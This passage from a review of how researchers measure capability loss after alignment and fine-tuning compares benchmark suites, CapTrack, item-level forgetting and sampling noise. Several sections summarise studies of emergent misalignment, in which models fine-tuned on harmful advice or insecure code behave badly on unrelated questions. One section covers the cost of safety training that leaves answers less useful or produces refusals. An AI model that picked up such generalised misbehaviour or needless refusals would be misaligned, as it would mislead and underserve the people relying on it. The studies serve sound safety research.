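There was also a large loss on PIQA that is not visible in the average. Because each question has two options, a model that guesses will score about 50%. The standard model beat that by 16 points and the model trained on the documents throughout beat it by only five, so the latter lost most of the ability that the test can detect. Tice and colleagues also describe MMLU as largely unchanged. That is fair for the model trained on the documents throughout, which lost two points, but the two trained on them later lost six.

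The fixed set was more useful for choosing among the models. Adding the documents only after midtraining lowered scores by about two points on average, roughly half the drop from adding them throughout. After SFT and DPO, the misalignment rate was 15.2% when the documents were added late and 13.2% when they were added throughout. A developer could reasonably prefer the late version, which also needs far less synthetic text and works on an existing base model.

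### Ruling out damage as an explanation

Small sets of tests are also useful in studies of misbehaviour. A damaged model can look well behaved, or it can look misaligned because it answers badly. A capability check can help rule out damage as the explanation in either case, and it only needs to detect damage large enough to account for the change in behaviour.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used eight benchmarks in this way. They tried to stop a model from picking up general bad behaviour when its training data includes harmful examples. They trained a base model with 120 billion parameters on documents describing a special mode, marked by an invented token, in which AI systems misbehave for research purposes. They then fine-tuned it on harmful medical, financial and sports advice with the token in the prompt, and tested it without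 the token. On questions unlike the harmful training data, its misalignment rate was 17%, compared with 41% for a model that had the same prompts but without this midtraining.

That gap could be misleading if the special midtraining had left the model less able to form a coherent harmful answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore ran every model on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, GSM8K, IFEval, CUTE, PIQA and PopQA. Scores on most of these tests fell in a narrow band across all the training methods. The researchers conclude only that catastrophic damage is not an obvious explanation for their main results. For one of the misalignment tests, they also used a grader that could label an answer incoherent instead of calling it aligned or misaligned, which guards more directly against the same error.

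Domingues and colleagues study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. Their definition excludes changes caused by lost capability, which they check for with a fixed rule. They measure capability as the average score on ARC-Challenge (harder school science questions), GSM8K and IFEval. If the average drops by more than five points and misalignment rises, they flag the result as potentially confounded. This is milder than a capability gate because the result stays in the study. When the fine-tuning data covers the same subject as one of the tests, they leave that test out of comparisons between subjects.

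Two of their eight models lost more than five points on average across the thirteen fine-tuning datasets. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.67 points and also had by far the largest rise in misalignment, so the researchers caution that damage to the model may account for part of that rise. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.85 points, but its misalignment rose only moderately. The larger Gemma-3-12B had almost the same rise in misalignment as Gemma-3-4B, while its capability score went up by 1.3 points. So misalignment can rise by that much without a loss of capability, though the loss could still have contributed in the smaller model.

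A five-point threshold on an average of three tests is fairly loose, because a model could lose fifteen points on one test and nothing on the others without exceeding it. This matters most for behaviours such as hallucination, because graders compare the model's answer with a known fact, and a model that has forgotten the fact will look worse. Of the three tests, only ARC-Challenge directly measures knowledge.

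Separate scores are more informative in such cases. One example is a study of false but otherwise harmless training data. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on answers that contradict what the model had already learned. One dataset assumed that Britain had voted to remain in the European Union in 2016, and another that Germany had never legalised recreational cannabis. For each dataset, the team also trained a control model on answers that gave the true outcome.

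MMLU scores stayed within about one point of the original model's, but IFEval scores were five to eight points lower in the models trained on false outcomes than in the controls. Lost knowledge is therefore a poor explanation for the misalignment, though some damage to instruction following remains possible. Training the controls on the true outcomes also lowered IFEval scores, so if Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had compared only with the original model, they would have attributed the whole drop to the false content. They would have found almost no loss with MMLU alone, which they scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, a method that can miss damage to written answers.

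Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence against damage as the cause. The team sorted wrong answers into five grades, from slightly wrong to absurd, and trained a separate model on each grade. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. If general damage were responsible, capability should have fallen as misalignment rose. There were some losses, including on MMLU after training on wrong trivia answers and on IFEval after training on wrong cooking answers, but they did not follow the grade of wrongness.

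The OpenAI researchers used a small set in a similar way to compare finished models. They had scores for thirteen OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations and wanted to know whether a model that did well on one tended to do well on others. This could happen only because more capable models score better on everything, so they combined each model's results on GPQA, HMMT and SWE-Bench Verified, an older coding benchmark, into one capability score and removed the part of each alignment score that it could predict. The average correlation between alignment evaluations fell from 0.107 to 0.063, still above the range expected by chance (−0.020 to 0.029), so capability explained some of the pattern but apparently not all of it.

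### Missing skills and the claim about gross damage

The main objection to these small sets is that most of them test neither coding nor tool use, two of the skills users and developers care about most.

| Source | Capability tests | Coding or tool use |
|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* | GPQA Diamond, HMMT, SWE-Bench Pro, instruction following | SWE-Bench Pro |
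| Tice and colleagues | MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K, PIQA, IFEval, PopQA, CUTE | None |
| O'Brien and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, GSM8K, IFEval, CUTE, PIQA, PopQA | None |
| Domingues and colleagues | ARC-Challenge, GSM8K, IFEval | None |
| Villegas-Suarez and colleagues | MMLU, IFEval | None |

SWE-Bench Pro is the only coding test in the table and the only test in which the model normally works as an agent. Leaving out such a test is easiest to defend for Tice and colleagues, whose small models could not use tools. It is harder to defend for the 120-billion-parameter model. After the special midtraining, O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 200,000 conversations, a quarter of which were about fixing problems in software projects. With their eight benchmarks, they could not tell whether the earlier midtraining had made the model worse at learning that skill. They acknowledge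 a related gap. The harmless traits they tested, such as answering in German, were probably ones the model already had, so it is still an open question whether their method lets a model acquire new abilities.

Ahmed's Hassaniya model shows how much one missing test can matter. Its average loss of 6.25 points would exceed the five-point threshold that Domingues and colleagues use, but without HumanEval the average would be only 3.7 points and the model would pass. Alignment training could produce equally uneven losses, which a set without a coding test would also miss.

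Defenders of small sets can reply that the tests are meant only to detect gross damage. That is a good reply when researchers use the tests to rule out damage as an explanation for behaviour. In the inoculation study, for example, a hidden loss in coding ability would be unlikely to explain why a model gave less harmful advice. The reply is weaker when researchers use the same kind of evidence to advise developers. Tice and colleagues conclude that their method "does not obviously impose a safety tax that warrants foregoing adoption". A developer whose customers mainly write software would want to see coding scores before agreeing.

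A small set of short-answer tests can miss even severe damage. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's average score on ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and IFEval rose by one point after fine-tuning, but the share of its answers that judges rated coherent fell by about 27 points. The judges were language models, and the prompts were designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the fall may be smaller in ordinary use. Still, a user would notice a model that rambles or misunderstands questions that much more often. The team discovered the problem only because it also rated open-ended answers for coherence.

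IFEval appears in four of the five sets and GSM8K in three, but studies that share benchmarks are also less comparable than they might seem, because testers did not always run them in the same way. For MMLU, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used 1,140 questions and answer-letter probabilities, so their scores may not be comparable with those from the full test or from written answers. Comparing score changes between studies is safer than comparing the scores themselves, because each study keeps the same settings before and after training.

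## The case for testing many kinds of behaviour

Training can leave a model's scores on standard benchmarks intact and still damage other things its users rely on. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) make this argument most fully in *CapTrack*. They trained Qwen3 Next 80B on legal material. Its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and by 0.7% on IFEval, so those two tests alone would have shown nothing wrong. But its score on questions in languages other than English fell by 16.4%. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues checked their models for damage with almost the same pair of tests, MMLU and IFEval.

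Most research on forgetting tests whether a model has lost facts or skills. Thede and colleagues define forgetting more broadly, as any systematic change from the starting model that harms its abilities, its default behaviour or how reliably it follows instructions. They reviewed thirteen earlier studies and found that none had measured tool use, citation, work with long documents, or whether a model keeps to its instructions over several turns. They built CapTrack, a single test suite that covers all of these.

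### How CapTrack is built

CapTrack sorts its measures into three groups: CAN, WILL and HOW. CAN covers what a model can do if prompted ideally. It includes the share of the model's HumanEval and MBPP programs that pass their unit tests, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K questions that a second model has reworded without changing their meaning. Accuracy on the reworded questions helps show whether training has made the model more dependent on exact phrasing.

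WILL covers what a model does by default. To measure coverage, a judge model splits a reference answer into separate claims and checks which appear in the tested model's answer. The team also cut the last 100 tokens, which contained the question, from a set of long prompts and recorded whether the model attempted a response or refused.

HOW covers how reliably a model follows instructions and formats. In one test, the model must put its answers to GSM8K and MMLU-Pro questions into a fixed data layout, and a program checks that the output is valid and has every required field. In another, a judge decides whether the model's reply to a follow-up question still follows the instructions from earlier in the conversation.

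Thede and colleagues assembled the suite from 28 existing benchmarks because they thought a new one would take too much work and soon become saturated. They cut the large benchmarks down to smaller samples. PopQA, for example, went from 14,300 questions to 1,000. The whole suite has about 19,300 test items, nearly twelve times as many as Ahmed used for the Hassaniya model, and it produces 52 measures. For each measure, they report the relative change from the starting model:

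relative change = (score after − score before) / score before

Thede and colleagues sort the results into five bands: none (a drop of less than 1%), minor (1% to 5%), moderate (5% to 10%), major (10% to 20%) and catastrophic (more than 20%). The drops are percentages of the starting score, not points. They acknowledge that this makes models with high starting scores look more stable, which complicates comparisons between model families.

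Fourteen of the 52 measures need a model as judge. To limit the judge's discretion, the team asked it one narrow question at a time, such as whether a text supports a single claim, and used a program to combine the answers. They chose GPT-4o-mini after comparing its scores on 100 answers per benchmark with those of other models, including the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they recomputed the relative changes with different judges, the standard deviation between judges averaged 1.1 percentage points, which is far less than the larger losses in the study but enough to move a result from "none" to "minor". Comparing judges with one another cannot reveal a bias they all share, such as a tendency to favour long answers.

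### Losses after legal and medical training

The main experiment used seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. Thede and colleagues trained each model with SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO, on legal or medical data mixed with general data. The SFT sets had 60,000 examples, half of them from the domain, and the DPO sets had 126,000, with 40% from the domain. SFT did the most damage, and the table shows the average change for each family after SFT on legal data.

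| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, mathematics and coding | −4.3% | −11.3% | Stable |
| Instruction following | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Consistency over several turns | −16.6% | −10.2% | Small loss |
| Coverage of the expected points | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Verbosity | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
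| Attempts at incomplete tasks | −17.5% | −54.9% | Little change |

The losses in the first row came mainly from mathematics and coding. That row also includes factual knowledge, so it probably understates the losses in those two skills. DPO alone largely preserved both skills. When the team ran DPO after SFT, the models recovered some of their mathematical ability, but the effect on coding was less consistent.

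Accuracy in other languages fell more. Llama models lost 29.4% after SFT and about 9% even after DPO, which did much less damage on most measures. Qwen models also lost heavily in other languages, although they kept their mathematics and coding. Gemma models lost mathematics and coding but very little in other languages. A few demanding tests may therefore miss serious damage, because a model can lose some skills while largely keeping others.

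Tool use was mostly stable, except that Llama lost 7.2% after SFT and Qwen lost 5.3% after DPO. These losses came mainly from a harder benchmark that requires several steps, while scores on BFCL's single-turn calls changed little. All three families cited sources less accurately after SFT, losing 4.6% to 8.2%. They still gave citations about as often and in the right format, but the sources were less likely to support the answer. Smaller models lost more in citation than larger ones, though for most capabilities the team found no consistent relationship between size and loss.

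In the main experiment, SFT had a learning rate five times as high as DPO's, and the two methods used different amounts of data. Thede and colleagues therefore compared them again using the same number of examples, share of domain data, learning rate and batch size. DPO still did much less damage. Its average loss was about 2.5%, close to the result of its original run, while losses after SFT reached about 12.7%. The kind of data still differed, because SFT learned from single answers and DPO from pairs of answers.

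DPO's smaller losses do not simply mean that it taught the models less. In the main experiment, scores on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, rose by an average of 4.3% after DPO and 2.3% after SFT. The evidence is more mixed in medicine. On a test of whether models can identify causal claims in biomedical text, all seven models did better after SFT than after DPO.

An average over the whole suite would have hidden much of this, because models whose overall average barely moved often had large losses in one group of measures. Thede and colleagues also found that the measures mostly changed independently. Two-thirds of the pairs of measures had correlations weaker than 0.3, which they take as a sign that few measures are redundant. Noisy measures would also correlate weakly, so this figure alone doesn't show that each measure captures something distinct.

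More measures also mean more chance findings. Even if training changed nothing, we would expect two or three of 52 independent measures to cross a 5% significance threshold. The team ran every evaluation three times, but repeating the tests doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The main patterns are less likely to be due to chance because they recurred across legal, medical and general training data. Isolated results, such as Qwen's loss in tool use after DPO, are less secure.

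### Whether a change in style is a loss

Some of the largest changes in the table are in verbosity and formatting, and these are the hardest to call losses. Gemma's verbosity score, which is based on the length of its answers and sentences, fell by 39%. That drop is in the catastrophic band, but a user who wants a two-sentence answer might prefer the new model. Because longer answers score higher, a model could also improve its result by padding.

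Thede and colleagues reply that they designed CapTrack to reveal changes and leave developers to judge them. They accept that concise, standardised answers suit some settings and that more refusals may reflect a more cautious policy. They add that many models with large changes in default behaviour kept stable scores in the CAN group, so their underlying abilities were probably intact. This is a reasonable defence of measuring style, but it fits poorly with their definition of forgetting as harmful change and with a scale on which large drops count as "catastrophic".

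A shorter answer is not much of a loss if it contains the same information, so measuring coverage can help show whether a model's shorter answers are worse. Qwen's answers became slightly shorter, and its coverage fell by only 0.9%. Llama's coverage fell by 14% and Gemma's by 18.5%, so their shorter answers probably left out things that readers wanted. This evidence is indirect, because CapTrack measures verbosity and coverage on different prompts.

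The medical experiment also compared the original and trained models more directly. GPT-4o-mini judged pairs of unlabelled answers, one from each model, to the kind of questions people ask doctors online. After SFT, the trained model won 8.9% to 42.2% of comparisons, depending on the model. After DPO, it won 68.8% to 88.5%. DPO had an advantage because its training data included preferences about this kind of medical advice. That does not explain why SFT made the answers worse than the originals, although a judge that favours long answers could have exaggerated the difference.

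The largest loss in the table, a 54.9% fall in Gemma's score for attempting incomplete tasks, is doubtful for another reason. These prompts have the question cut off, and Thede and colleagues say the right response is to recognise that the task is incomplete, rather than invent an answer or refuse. Yet the score is the share of responses that attempt the task instead of refusing. If a model correctly replied that it could see no question to answer, a judge might count that as a refusal, which would lower the model's score.

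One change in style can also lower several scores at once. Verbosity, formatting and consistency over several turns tended to change together, which Thede and colleagues attribute to a shared shift in how the models respond. An average of all the measures would count that shift more than once.

Developers often use alignment training to change refusals or tone, which is a further reason to keep default behaviour out of the average when evaluating that training. CapTrack counts more refusals of harmful requests as an improvement, so successful safety training could raise the suite's average and offset a loss in coding. This would break Kim and colleagues' condition that benchmarks for the alignment tax must not overlap with the alignment training material. Developers could instead decide before training which changes in style and refusals they want, then report style and refusals separately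 from the average.

### From domain training to alignment training

Thede and colleagues trained already-aligned models to do better in law and medicine, so their results apply to alignment training only by analogy. They say the findings may not extend to alignment with RL. In a preliminary test, they trained three models on legal data with GRPO, an RL method, and found average losses of about 4%, comparable to those from DPO. This test used RL, but its aim was not alignment either.

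The analogy has some support, since developers also use SFT and DPO for alignment, and the legal content does not appear to have caused the losses. Models trained on the same amount of general data from Tülu 3 instead of the legal mixture lost slightly more in mathematics and reasoning but handled reworded prompts better. Neither kind of data consistently preserved capabilities better. The analogy is weaker when alignment training starts from a base model. Such a model has no settled way of answering questions, so its default behaviour is a poor baseline for judging what the training changed.

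Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, found similarly uneven effects after a different kind of training. They used RL to train a 30-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages, with rewards for mathematics, structured output, workplace tool use and multiple-choice answers. None of the rewards depended on the language of the answer. The model's score on MATH (competition problems) rose by 36 points, mostly because it put more of its answers in the expected box. On XQuAD, where the model must find answers in a passage, its F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) rose by 11.7 points in English but fell by 19.3 in the Indian languages.

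On the Indian-language version, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. Users asking questions in Hindi or Tamil would have noticed this at once, but an English test suite would have shown only improvement. A similar switch to English might explain part of the multilingual loss in CapTrack.

Raj and colleagues also trained a second version with added rewards for following instructions in Indian languages. The two versions had almost the same average score, but the second scored 11 to 27 points higher on the four Indian-language tests where the first had declined, and about 13 points lower on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. The team trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

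*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) provides more direct evidence on safety training. The study compared four open-weight models with versions in which a weight edit had removed most of the tendency to refuse. Each model answered 300 harmless but risky-sounding prompts in each of six languages, and a judge model chose the more helpful answer in each pair. The paper defines the safety cost as the share of comparisons won by the edited version. For most of the models, this share was higher in other languages than in English.

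Refusals explained much of the difference between languages on the hardest set of prompts, but little of it on the other two sets. When both versions answered, the judge's most common reason for preferring an answer was that it was more informative, for example because it gave more practical steps or covered more ground. Safety training can therefore make answers less useful without making the model refuse, which supports including a measure like coverage. The judge was fairly reliable, choosing the same winner as a native speaker in 88% to 93% of comparisons where neither called a tie.

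Editing the weights may have had other effects, so Yoon and colleagues also trained a matched pair of models from Qwen3-8B-Base. Both were trained on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, plus 20,000 English safety examples for one model and 20,000 more ordinary instructions for the other. The model without safety data won 57.9% of comparisons in English but an average of 41.6% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. This reverses the pattern in most of the released models, though it matches the released Qwen3-32B. The safety examples were all in English, so they may have had less effect in other languages. Two equally helpful models would each win half of their comparisons if there were no ties, so 41.6% does not show that safety training made the model less helpful in those four languages.

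Yoon and colleagues also point out that ordinary test questions rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour. CapTrack is a broad suite, but it measures refusals of harmless requests with GSM8K arithmetic problems, which few models would mistake for dangerous requests. To use it to evaluate safety training, developers would need to add harmless prompts that sound risky and score the answers for usefulness as well as refusals.

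## The case for comparing answers item by item

A model can lose some correct answers and gain others within a single benchmark, so its average score may hardly change. Adding more benchmarks does not solve this problem. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) therefore compare a model's answers to each question before and after training. They argue that learning one fact does not make up for forgetting another, though an average treats the two as interchangeable. A model that learns about one US president still can't answer questions about another it has forgotten, and a programmer who needs the syntax of one cloud service gains nothing if the model improves on a different one.

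The idea came from computer vision, where *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) used the term "negative flips" for items that an old model got right and its replacement gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026) give examples from language models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. In a HumanEval problem, the program must count the collisions when n cars drive in each direction. The older model's program correctly returned n × n, but the newer one's returned n(n − 1)/2.

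### The four outcomes

Every item in a before-and-after comparison has one of four outcomes.

| Before training | After training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Retention |
| Right | Wrong | Forgetting |
| Wrong | Right | Backward transfer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Non-acquisition |

For a benchmark with N items, Harmon and colleagues define

F = (items right before and wrong after) / N

BT = (items wrong before and right after) / N

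where F is forgetting and BT is backward transfer. The fall in accuracy equals F − BT, so on a single benchmark the alignment tax is simply the difference between the two. A tax of zero could mean that no answers changed, or that the model lost 10% of the items and gained another 10%.

Ahmed's Hassaniya model, for example, went from 145 solved HumanEval problems to 122. It lost at least 23, but if it also gained the ability to solve ten new ones, it lost 33. Evaluators who saved the result for each item can count the losses and gains without running more tests. Paired significance tests use the same two counts.

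### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, some of these changes are due to chance. A model that guesses the right option before training and a wrong one afterwards appears to have lost knowledge it never had. If two models answer true-or-false questions at random, F is 25%, because the first model is right on half the questions and the second is wrong on half of those.

To estimate this effect, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. Let a be its accuracy and x the share of items it gets right by luck. Its wrong answers, 1 − a, are then all failed guesses. A random guess fails (k − 1)/k of the time, so there is one lucky guess for every k − 1 failed ones:

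x = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

A false loss requires a lucky guess before training and a wrong answer afterwards. If the two events are independent, their probabilities multiply:

chance forgetting = [(1 − a(before)) / (k − 1)] × (1 − a(after))

Corrected forgetting is F minus this amount, or zero if the result would be negative.

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a test with four options, and no answers go from wrong to right. Raw forgetting is 10 points. Before training, the model got 20% of the items wrong, so it got about 6.67% right by luck. After training, it gets 30% wrong. Chance forgetting is 0.0667 × 0.30 = 0.02, or 2 points, which leaves 8 points of corrected forgetting. Harmon and colleagues report about 6 points, which does not match their formula.

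The formula for chance backward transfer gives the same amount. The correction therefore lowers F and BT equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged, unless one of them reaches zero.

The correction may be too small for a model that knows many of the answers. For example, a model that knows 60 of 100 answers on a four-option test and guesses the other 40 gets 10 of the guesses right, so its accuracy is 70%. If it guesses again, it will miss about 7.5 of those 10, but the formula gives chance forgetting of only 3 points (0.10 × 0.30). This is because the formula applies the failure rate for all items, 30%, to guessed items, which the model fails 75% of the time.

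However, real models do not guess this way. A model that tends to choose the same option whenever it is unsure will repeat many of its guesses, so fewer of its answers will change. The best check is to run the comparison on a model that has not changed. INTELLECT-2 comes close, since Harmon and colleagues suspect that RL training barely altered it. After the correction, it showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer overall, so few false losses remained. But it was a strong model that probably guessed less often than most.

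### Losses and gains after instruction tuning

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 trained models with the checkpoints they came from. They used twelve mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, which divide into almost 100 subjects, and six sets of mathematics problems with written answers. They call forgetting low if it is below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%.

Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, is the closest to alignment training of the kinds studied. The table gives forgetting first and backward transfer second, as percentages.

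| Category | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3 / 3.9 | 16.5 / 5.2 | 15.2 / 3.0 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 / 10.8 | 15.0 / 7.5 | 15.3 / 7.7 |
| Liberal arts | 7.6 / 9.8 | 6.6 / 5.7 | 5.3 / 4.6 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 / 15.1 | 5.4 / 11.9 | 4.4 / 9.5 |
| Mathematics, mostly multiple choice | 7.3 / 19.3 | 4.2 / 19.0 | 4.5 / 15.9 |
| Mathematics, written answers | 1.6 / 11.8 | 2.6 / 18.7 | 3.9 / 18.6 |
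| Overall | 10.8 / 11.4 | 8.2 / 11.0 | 6.7 / 8.2 |

Overall forgetting was low to moderate, with the largest losses in culture and knowledge and the largest gains in mathematics. Llama's losses and gains almost cancelled out, so someone looking only at its average would have seen little change. Other kinds of training had very different effects. For example, OpenMath2 8B, which was trained extensively on mathematics, lost 28.8% overall and gained only 4.2%.

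The category names make the losses sound broader than they were. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations. "Knowledge" includes counting objects and answering questions about short texts as well as general facts. The liberal arts category covers nineteen MMLU subjects, including history, law and philosophy, and forgetting there was only 5% to 8%. The study therefore supports the claim that training affects subjects unevenly more strongly than the claim that instruction tuning erases cultural knowledge.

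Harmon and colleagues also used different prompts for the two versions of each model. The base models' prompts included solved examples, while the instruction-tuned models' prompts contained only the question and directions for answering. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that F can include answers the model retains but no longer gives.

### False losses from sampling

The suite has no tasks in which the model writes programs or calls tools. The four outcomes apply to those tasks too, but the main source of error is variation between attempts rather than lucky guessing. A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next without any training in between. Lucky guessing hardly matters, because a model is very unlikely to produce a working program by picking words at random.

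The size of this effect follows from a short calculation, which Harmon and colleagues do not make. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, both before and after training. The chance that it succeeds the first time and fails the second is

p × (1 − p)

This is zero for problems that the model always or never solves, and it peaks at 25% when p is 0.5. If p is 0.5 for 20% of the items in a suite, and the model always or never solves the rest, then

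false forgetting = 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

An unchanged model will appear to forget 5% of the suite and learn another 5%. These chance gains and losses tend to cancel out in the average, so in this respect F is harder to measure than the average. Adding more items of the same kind does not help, because the false losses grow in proportion.

A model's answers can change between runs even at temperature zero, when it always picks the most probable token. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an untrained Qwen3-8B twice on 200 mathematics problems at this setting. On the second run, it failed 9 problems it had solved the first time and solved 6 it had failed. The main cause was batching, in which a server processes many requests together. In a separate test, 16 answers changed between right and wrong when 64 requests ran at once, but only 4 did when the requests ran one at a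 time.

Tool-using agents can vary even more between identical runs. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) reports reruns of web agents at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. In the three main configurations, 12.1% to 14.3% of tasks had a different outcome the second time, and false losses were roughly 5% to 8%.

In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared thirteen fine-tuned models with their base models, using one temperature-zero answer per question. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, nine of the thirteen lost between 2.4% and 5.0% of the items. Xu and colleagues' untrained model lost 4.5% on problems from the same set, so much of the apparent forgetting in those nine models could be noise. Noise is less likely to explain the largest loss, 19.2%, which occurred in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

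The same difficulty appears in the study by Harmon and colleagues, where the nearly unchanged INTELLECT-2 lost 4.0% of the problems with written mathematics answers and gained 6.1%. The instruction-tuned models in the table lost less, 1.6% to 3.9%, so their losses are weak evidence of forgetting. The comparison is rough because INTELLECT-2's starting model solved far more of the problems, which left more correct answers to lose.

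### Repeated sampling

Evaluators can reduce false forgetting by estimating each item's success rate from many attempts before and after training. Suppose they run each item ten times before training and ten times after, and count it as lost only if the model goes from at least eight successes to at most two. An item with an unchanged success rate of 50% has about a 5.5% chance of meeting each condition and a 0.3% chance of meeting both. In the earlier example, false forgetting drops from 5% of the suite to 0.06%. This rule will usually miss a real decline from 70% to 40%, so evaluators should also look at the change in each item's success rate.

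Harmon and colleagues calculated F from single attempts in at least three runs per benchmark and averaged the results. Averaging makes F more precise but doesn't remove false losses, because every run contains the same expected share of them. They also tried a stricter count, which uses only items where two runs agreed before training and the same two agreed afterwards. In the example, this would reduce false forgetting from 5% to about 1.5%. On their multiple-choice tests, the stricter count was highly correlated with corrected forgetting, which supports their main pattern but not necessarily the exact percentages.

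Xu and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem and counted a problem as lost if its success rate fell from at least 50% to below 41%. By this rule, the untrained model lost 1 of 200 problems and gained none. They then trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers and tested it on 1,163 problems, chosen because the original model solved them only some of the time. The trained models lost between 88 and 106 of these problems, compared with about 8 for an untrained model, so most of the losses came from training rather than sampling noise. The rate of forgetting would be lower on a normal benchmark, which contains fewer borderline problems.

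Some losses persist even when the model gets many attempts. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), an RL-trained model could solve 33 problems early in training that it could not solve at the end. The final model still solved none of them when given up to 2,048 attempts at each, but it solved all 33 comparison problems within 64 attempts.

Repeated sampling can also reveal changes that don't show up in single answers. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with ten samples per question. Accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, but 11.0% of the questions showed what Cacioli calls a reliable improvement and 10.3% a reliable decline. A comparison of single temperature-zero answers missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes it found were not reliable.

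Cacioli's threshold is lenient, since a difference of two answers in ten counts as reliable. A model with a constant 50% chance of answering a question correctly would show a difference at least that large between two sets of ten answers about half the time. Some of the reported changes are therefore probably noise, but the median reliable change was five answers in ten, which chance would rarely produce.

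Running ten or more attempts per item may take too much compute on long coding or tool-use tasks. Evaluators can instead rerun both models only on the items whose outcome changed, and count only the new attempts. Including the original attempts would bias the result, because evaluators used them to choose the items. The reruns remove many false losses but cannot find declines that the first comparison missed.

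### Whether skills are interchangeable

Harmon and colleagues' argument is weaker for skills than for facts. Suppose two programming problems both require the model to sort a list and remove duplicates. If the model solved only the first before training and solves only the second afterward, it may be no worse at programming. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that most benchmarks are samples from a larger set of possible questions, used to estimate an underlying ability. The specific questions matter only in special cases, such as a driving test that draws on a published list. If the items are interchangeable, the average is the better measure, and F mostly adds detail that developers can ignore.

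"Coding" and "mathematics" are collections of narrower skills. A model could improve at short Python functions and get worse at database queries, which would be a loss for a developer who needs the queries. Evaluators can look for this by sorting the items the model lost and gained by subject, programming language or type of tool. If the items are interchangeable, the two groups should have a similar mix. If the losses cluster in one area, the model has probably lost a narrower skill.

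Cacioli found some clustering of this kind. Llama 3.1 improved on more questions than it declined on in economics, law and psychology, but declined on more in physics. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the decline was in law. The association between subject and change was weak, though unlikely to be due to chance. The questions were multiple choice, so similar patterns have yet to be shown in coding or tool use.

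Small benchmarks will rarely show whether a cluster of lost problems is more than chance. In Sheng and Lu's comparisons, each update lost only 10 to 17 HumanEval problems, based on single answers. After evaluators remove the false losses, they may have too few left to tell.

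## Whether single-answer tests predict multi-step tool use

Many researchers check for an alignment tax only with single-answer tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), for example, reports that a safety method did not reduce general ability, based on nearly unchanged scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks). Gemma 2 9B went from 70.6% to 70.7% on MMLU and from 35.4% to 35.6% on MATH. None of the four tests involves tools. A small suite of such tests is enough for a model that will work as an agent only if the scores track performance on long tasks. Otherwise, developers have to run tool-use tasks from start to finish.

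### How small losses grow over many steps

Errors can compound over the steps of a task as they do over the tokens of a written solution. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any error ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ.

| Reliability per step | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 36% |
| Difference in points | 3 | 13 | 31 |

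Evaluators could easily mistake a three-point loss on a one-step test for noise, but here it nearly halves the agent's success rate over 20 steps.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states that this formula assumes each step has the same, independent chance of success and the agent never corrects a mistake. Neither assumption holds for real agents. If all of an agent's errors fall in the same 5% of tasks, perhaps because it cannot use one particular tool, it still completes the other 95% no matter how long they are.

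Recovering from errors also weakens the effect. An agent that repairs a share r of its errors has an effective per-step reliability of p + (1 − p) × r. If r is 80%, the two agents in the table complete 92% and 82% of 20-step tasks, so the difference shrinks from 31 points to about 10. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) suggests that recovery matters in practice. Training small models to recover from failed tool calls raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks from 7.8% to 20.4%, though some of that gain may have come from better first attempts.

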